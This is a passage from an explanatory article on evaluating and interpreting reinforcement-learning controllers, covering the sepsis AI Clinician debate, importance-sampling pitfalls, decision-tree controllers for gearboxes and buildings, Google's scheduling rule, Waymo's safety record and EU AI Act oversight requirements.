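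On 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals, the team estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors. These values roughly correspond to survival rates. Later rewards count for less, and patients in the training data had about 14 four-hour steps on average, so a policy that saved everyone would score about 87. On that basis, the doctors' score corresponds to about 83% survival, close to the true figure of 84%, and the policy's score to about 98%. Even if later rewards counted in full, the policy's score would correspond to 92%. An improvement of this size is a reason to examine the estimate, because new sepsis treatments had repeatedly failed to reduce deaths in the preceding decade.

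### Why past records give uncertain estimates

No patient in the records received treatment from the AI Clinician, so the team had to estimate its return from patients whom doctors treated. The method, weighted importance sampling, counts a patient more heavily if the doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Each patient's weight is

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

where Π multiplies the terms for all time steps, π is the new policy's probability of giving the treatment the patient received, and μ is the doctors' probability of giving it. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' returns.

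If doctors choose the recommended dose 30% of the time and the new policy always does, each match multiplies a patient's weight by about 3.3, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. A patient whose doses all match over 14 steps has a weight of about 21 million. Komorowski and his co-authors avoided zeros by letting their policy depart from its own recommendation 1% of the time, but the weights remain very uneven.

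Researchers measure this unevenness with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 500 patients, it is 500 if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 for a neural sepsis policy tested on 500 patients, one of whom had 499.9 of the total weight of 500.

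*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) uses such estimates to compare sepsis policies on the same scale from −100 to 100, with 2,297 test patients at a time. Its decision trees recommend the treatments that doctors most often give to similar patients.

| Policy | Estimated value | Middle half of estimates | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
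| Doctors | 71.6 | 70.7 to 72.2 | 2,297 |
| Tree, most common treatment | 74.1 | 66.8 to 82.9 | 64.1 |
| Tree, three most common treatments | 75.1 | 73.7 to 76.6 | 628.9 |
| Neural network, deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 70.9 to 98.9 | 1.7 |
| Neural network, conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 34.4 to 85.2 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7 to 99.6 | 1.6 |

Choosing treatments at random appears to save almost everyone. That result is implausible, and the estimate for the deep Q-learning network is no better supported. The readable tree's estimated return is 15 points lower than the network's, but that gap depends on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. Rudin's proposed rule would be hard to apply here, because neither a company nor a regulator could show from these records whether a readable policy performs as well as a network.

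### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a similar oddity in the original results. A policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models the original team had built. They argue that the method gives almost no weight to patients whom the doctors treated differently from the policy. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

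They also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended nothing during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They blame the four-hour steps as well. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same four hours, the averaged record may make it look as if doctors gave the drug to someone with normal blood pressure.

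Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the critics used different data and a different model, and that one patient's case is weak evidence. They explain that the no-drug policy scores well because the method evaluates it only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician cannot have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

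The reply shows that the AI Clinician does not simply withhold treatment. But it also acknowledges that the method can score a plainly bad policy above the doctors because of which patients it counts, so the AI Clinician's high score is weak evidence. The reply reports that more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, doctors chose it less often, and each match multiplies a patient's weight by about 20 or more.

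The two teams also disagreed about the explanation. Jeter and colleagues imagine a policy that copies the doctors but withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. A ranking of measurements by importance would show that other illnesses affect the policy's decisions, but not that it withdraws treatment because of them. Komorowski and colleagues defend the ranking as an overall guide and agree that it cannot explain an individual patient's treatment. If the imagined policy were a small decision tree, a doctor could see the leaf that withdraws treatment.

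They also write that the system is "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, later defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and assessed the AI Clinician against them. This kind of assessment does not require anyone to read the policy. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the first British study was to run the system in "shadow mode", without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. Veeva's trial listing for the next study, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes running the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. These are steps towards a clinical trial, and the doctors still decide the doses.

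### When more patients do not help

A larger effective sample would not remove confounding, which occurs when something influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found a form of it in the reward. Rhee trained policies to choose drugs that prevent clots on the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reward depended mainly on the patient's disability three months later, which reflects how severe the stroke was as well as how good the treatment was.

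Importance sampling was useless because its effective sample was only 0.21% of the patients. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second model to predict the new policy's return. This avoids extreme weights, but the model has to extrapolate to treatments that doctors rarely gave. When the reward included a penalty for early deterioration, the policy seemed to outperform the doctors by 0.0101 in return (p = 0.0002).

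Rhee then subtracted from the reward the part a model could predict from the patient's condition before treatment. The advantage fell by 75%, to 0.0025, and was no longer statistically significant. The subtraction can also remove some of the real effect of treatment, but Rhee estimates that it removes no more than 27%. Most of the advantage therefore probably came from the severity of the strokes.

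In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving another vasopressor. They explained the policy afterwards with Shapley values, a kind of feature attribution. In the records of 10,217 patients, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87%, usually earlier than the doctors, who started it in 31%. When the doctors' decisions matched the policy's, the odds of death were 19% lower.

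But doctors often add vasopressin because a patient is getting worse. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, discusses evidence that survival depends on how ill the patient is when the drug is started, not on the exact timing. Kalimouttou and his co-authors adjusted for recorded severity and ran several checks for unrecorded factors, which makes their result more credible, but only a trial that assigned the timing at random could settle the question. A critical-care specialist quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* also cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than doctors.

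### Readable treatment policies

Statisticians had methods for learning readable treatment policies before the AI Clinician appeared. *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, 2016) presents a method for learning a list of if-then rules for each stage of treatment. It argues that researchers often want such a policy to suggest hypotheses for further study, and that experts can learn more from rules they understand than from a more flexible model.

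Matsson and his co-authors fit a tree to the doctors' own decisions. Each leaf groups patients who tend to receive the same treatments, and the policy recommends the most common one. Most rheumatoid arthritis patients stay on the same drug, so for that disease they use separate trees to predict whether a patient will change treatment and which drug will come next. In rheumatoid arthritis, the trees predicted the doctors' choices slightly better than a neural network with access to the full medical history, but in sepsis they did slightly worse.

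The arthritis policy had an effective sample size of 406, against at most 7.3 for the policies trained by reinforcement learning. Its estimated benefit was 1.8 points on a disease activity scale where a score of 10 separates low from moderate activity. The sepsis tree's benefit is less certain, because the range of its estimates includes the doctors' score. Patients who receive the usual treatment may also be simpler cases, for reasons the records may not show.

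These estimates are more reliable because the policy stays close to what doctors already do, and a neural network restricted to common treatments would have the same advantage. With a tree, doctors can also see which patients are grouped together and notice if an important difference is missing. However, a policy built from common treatments will miss any better treatment that doctors rarely try.

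A third kind of policy bases each decision on past cases. In *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023), the controller estimates the value of a treatment as a weighted average of outcomes in similar cases. If three cases have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and outcomes of 80, 60 and −20, the estimate is 54. The controller rejects any treatment for which the past cases are too different from the present one. A doctor can look up the three cases, but a neural network measures the similarity, so part of the reasoning is still hidden. The team tested the controller on five simulated tasks and one set of real medical records.

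### A gearbox controlled by a table

Carmakers already use readable controllers, because much of the software in an engine or gearbox consists of look-up tables that engineers tune by hand. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, used a neural network to produce a better table for an automatic gearbox. The policy selects a gear based on the car's speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position. The reward penalises fuel use and deviation from a prescribed speed.

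They first tried to learn a table directly, but it needed too much training and someone had to choose the intervals in advance. They therefore trained networks, recorded each network's choice at 100 values of each input, and fitted trees of limited depth to the results. Converting a tree to a table loses nothing. If the tree uses N₁, N₂ and N₃ different thresholds for the three inputs, the number of entries is

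(N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × (N₃ + 1)

A tree three tests deep had two thresholds for the car's speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal. These split the three inputs into ranges, giving 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. The results below come from the driving test used for training. A fault means the car's speed left the permitted range, and the test allows ten faults.

| Controller | Miles per gallon | Faults |
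|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing table, tuned for fuel economy | 38.76 | 8 |

The tree improved on the existing table by 5%, but kept only 27% of the network's gain in fuel economy. The researchers also picked it because it was the smallest tree that beat the existing table. Trees of this size did worse and varied more on other driving tests, while trees of depth 6 held up better. But a tree of that depth can have 63 branching tests, and if these were spread evenly over the three inputs with no repeats, the table would have 22³ = 10,648 entries.

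Reading the table exposed a fault. At high speed with a light foot on the pedal, the car should stay in eighth gear, but one entry selects fifth when the engine is running fast. Laflamme and her co-authors point out that an engineer could change that entry to 8 and retest the table. The policy also changes gear much more often than the existing one, because the reward ignores comfort and wear. This is harder to see in the table than in a plot of the gears over time.

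The team tested the table in simulation and inside the simulated control software, but not in a real car. They say they avoided a neural network mainly because of regulation, since ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard for vehicle software, does not account for machine learning. Driverless taxis use neural networks despite the standard.

### Heating, cooling and computing jobs

Trees have also done well in simulated buildings. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024), An, Ding and Du distilled a controller for heating and air conditioning into a decision tree. The original controller searched at random for good settings, using a learned model of the building. The tree saved 68.4% more energy than the previous best method of this type and improved comfort by 14.8%. The 68.4% compares savings, so if the older method had cut a building's energy use by 10%, the tree would have cut it by about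 17%. The tree probably gained partly because it always makes the same choice in the same conditions, while a random search does not.

Opaque controllers have gone further in real buildings. In 2022, Luo and colleagues at DeepMind reported live experiments in which reinforcement learning cut cooling energy at two commercial sites by about 9% and 13%. Google had already let neural networks control the cooling in some of its data centres in 2018, with average savings of around 30%. In those data centres, the local control system checked each action against safety limits, much like a shield, and operators could take over at any time.

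Google made a different choice for assigning computing jobs to machines. A job needs both processor time and memory, and if a machine runs out of one, the rest of the other goes to waste. In 2025, Google DeepMind described how AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, had found a better rule for choosing the machine. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

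−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and higher scores are better. The last two terms favour machines where the job would use up both resources in the same proportion. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, because the job would take half of its cores but only an eighth of its memory.

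Google tested the rule in a simulator on past workloads and then deployed it across all its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Google says it chose the rule over deep reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. This is the clearest case of a company choosing readable code for a large working system. But Google gave up no performance by choosing it, and the rule depends on only two quantities, both with obvious meanings. The cooling system suggests that Google will also accept a neural network when it can limit the harm the network could do.

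### Driverless cars

The strongest case for an opaque controller comes from driverless taxis. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Although this is the company's own analysis, it counts real crashes on public roads, and no readable driving policy has a comparable record. London thinks this kind of evidence should matter more than an explanation.

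Much of Waymo's driving system is learned. In December 2025, the company explained that neural networks interpret the sensor data, predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. A separate onboard layer checks the path before the car follows it. The safety record therefore reflects the networks, the checks, the maps and the company's operating rules together, and does not show how safe the networks would be alone.

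The figure also covers only harms common enough to measure. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison. Some dangerous behaviour does not appear in crash statistics. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, so these incidents would not have changed the 82% figure.

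To prevent this from happening again, engineers need to know whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and drove in anyway. A readable planner would make it easier to tell which happened, provided the car also recorded its vision system's output.

### What the rules require

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Developers must provide instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it.

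Neither article requires a system to be inherently interpretable. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools and methods available, which leaves room for a neural network with post-hoc explanations. But a hospital could not satisfy it with just any saliency map, because the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly.

The Act originally set these articles to apply to a list of high-risk uses, including safety components in electricity supply, from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. The amendments known as the "digital omnibus" postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The two articles mostly don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves these to the laws for their industries. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those laws.

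The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It separates the explanations that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and other users need during operation. Explanations for users should be understandable, relevant, suitably detailed and given at the right time. The guidance does not require a readable model. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them and leaves reinforcement learning for a later version, so it does not yet explain how to certify the policies discussed here, whether they are decision trees or neural networks.

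Rudin's proposed rule is stricter than the Act or the guidance. Neither requires developers to look for a readable model that performs equally well, or to report how well the best readable model performed.
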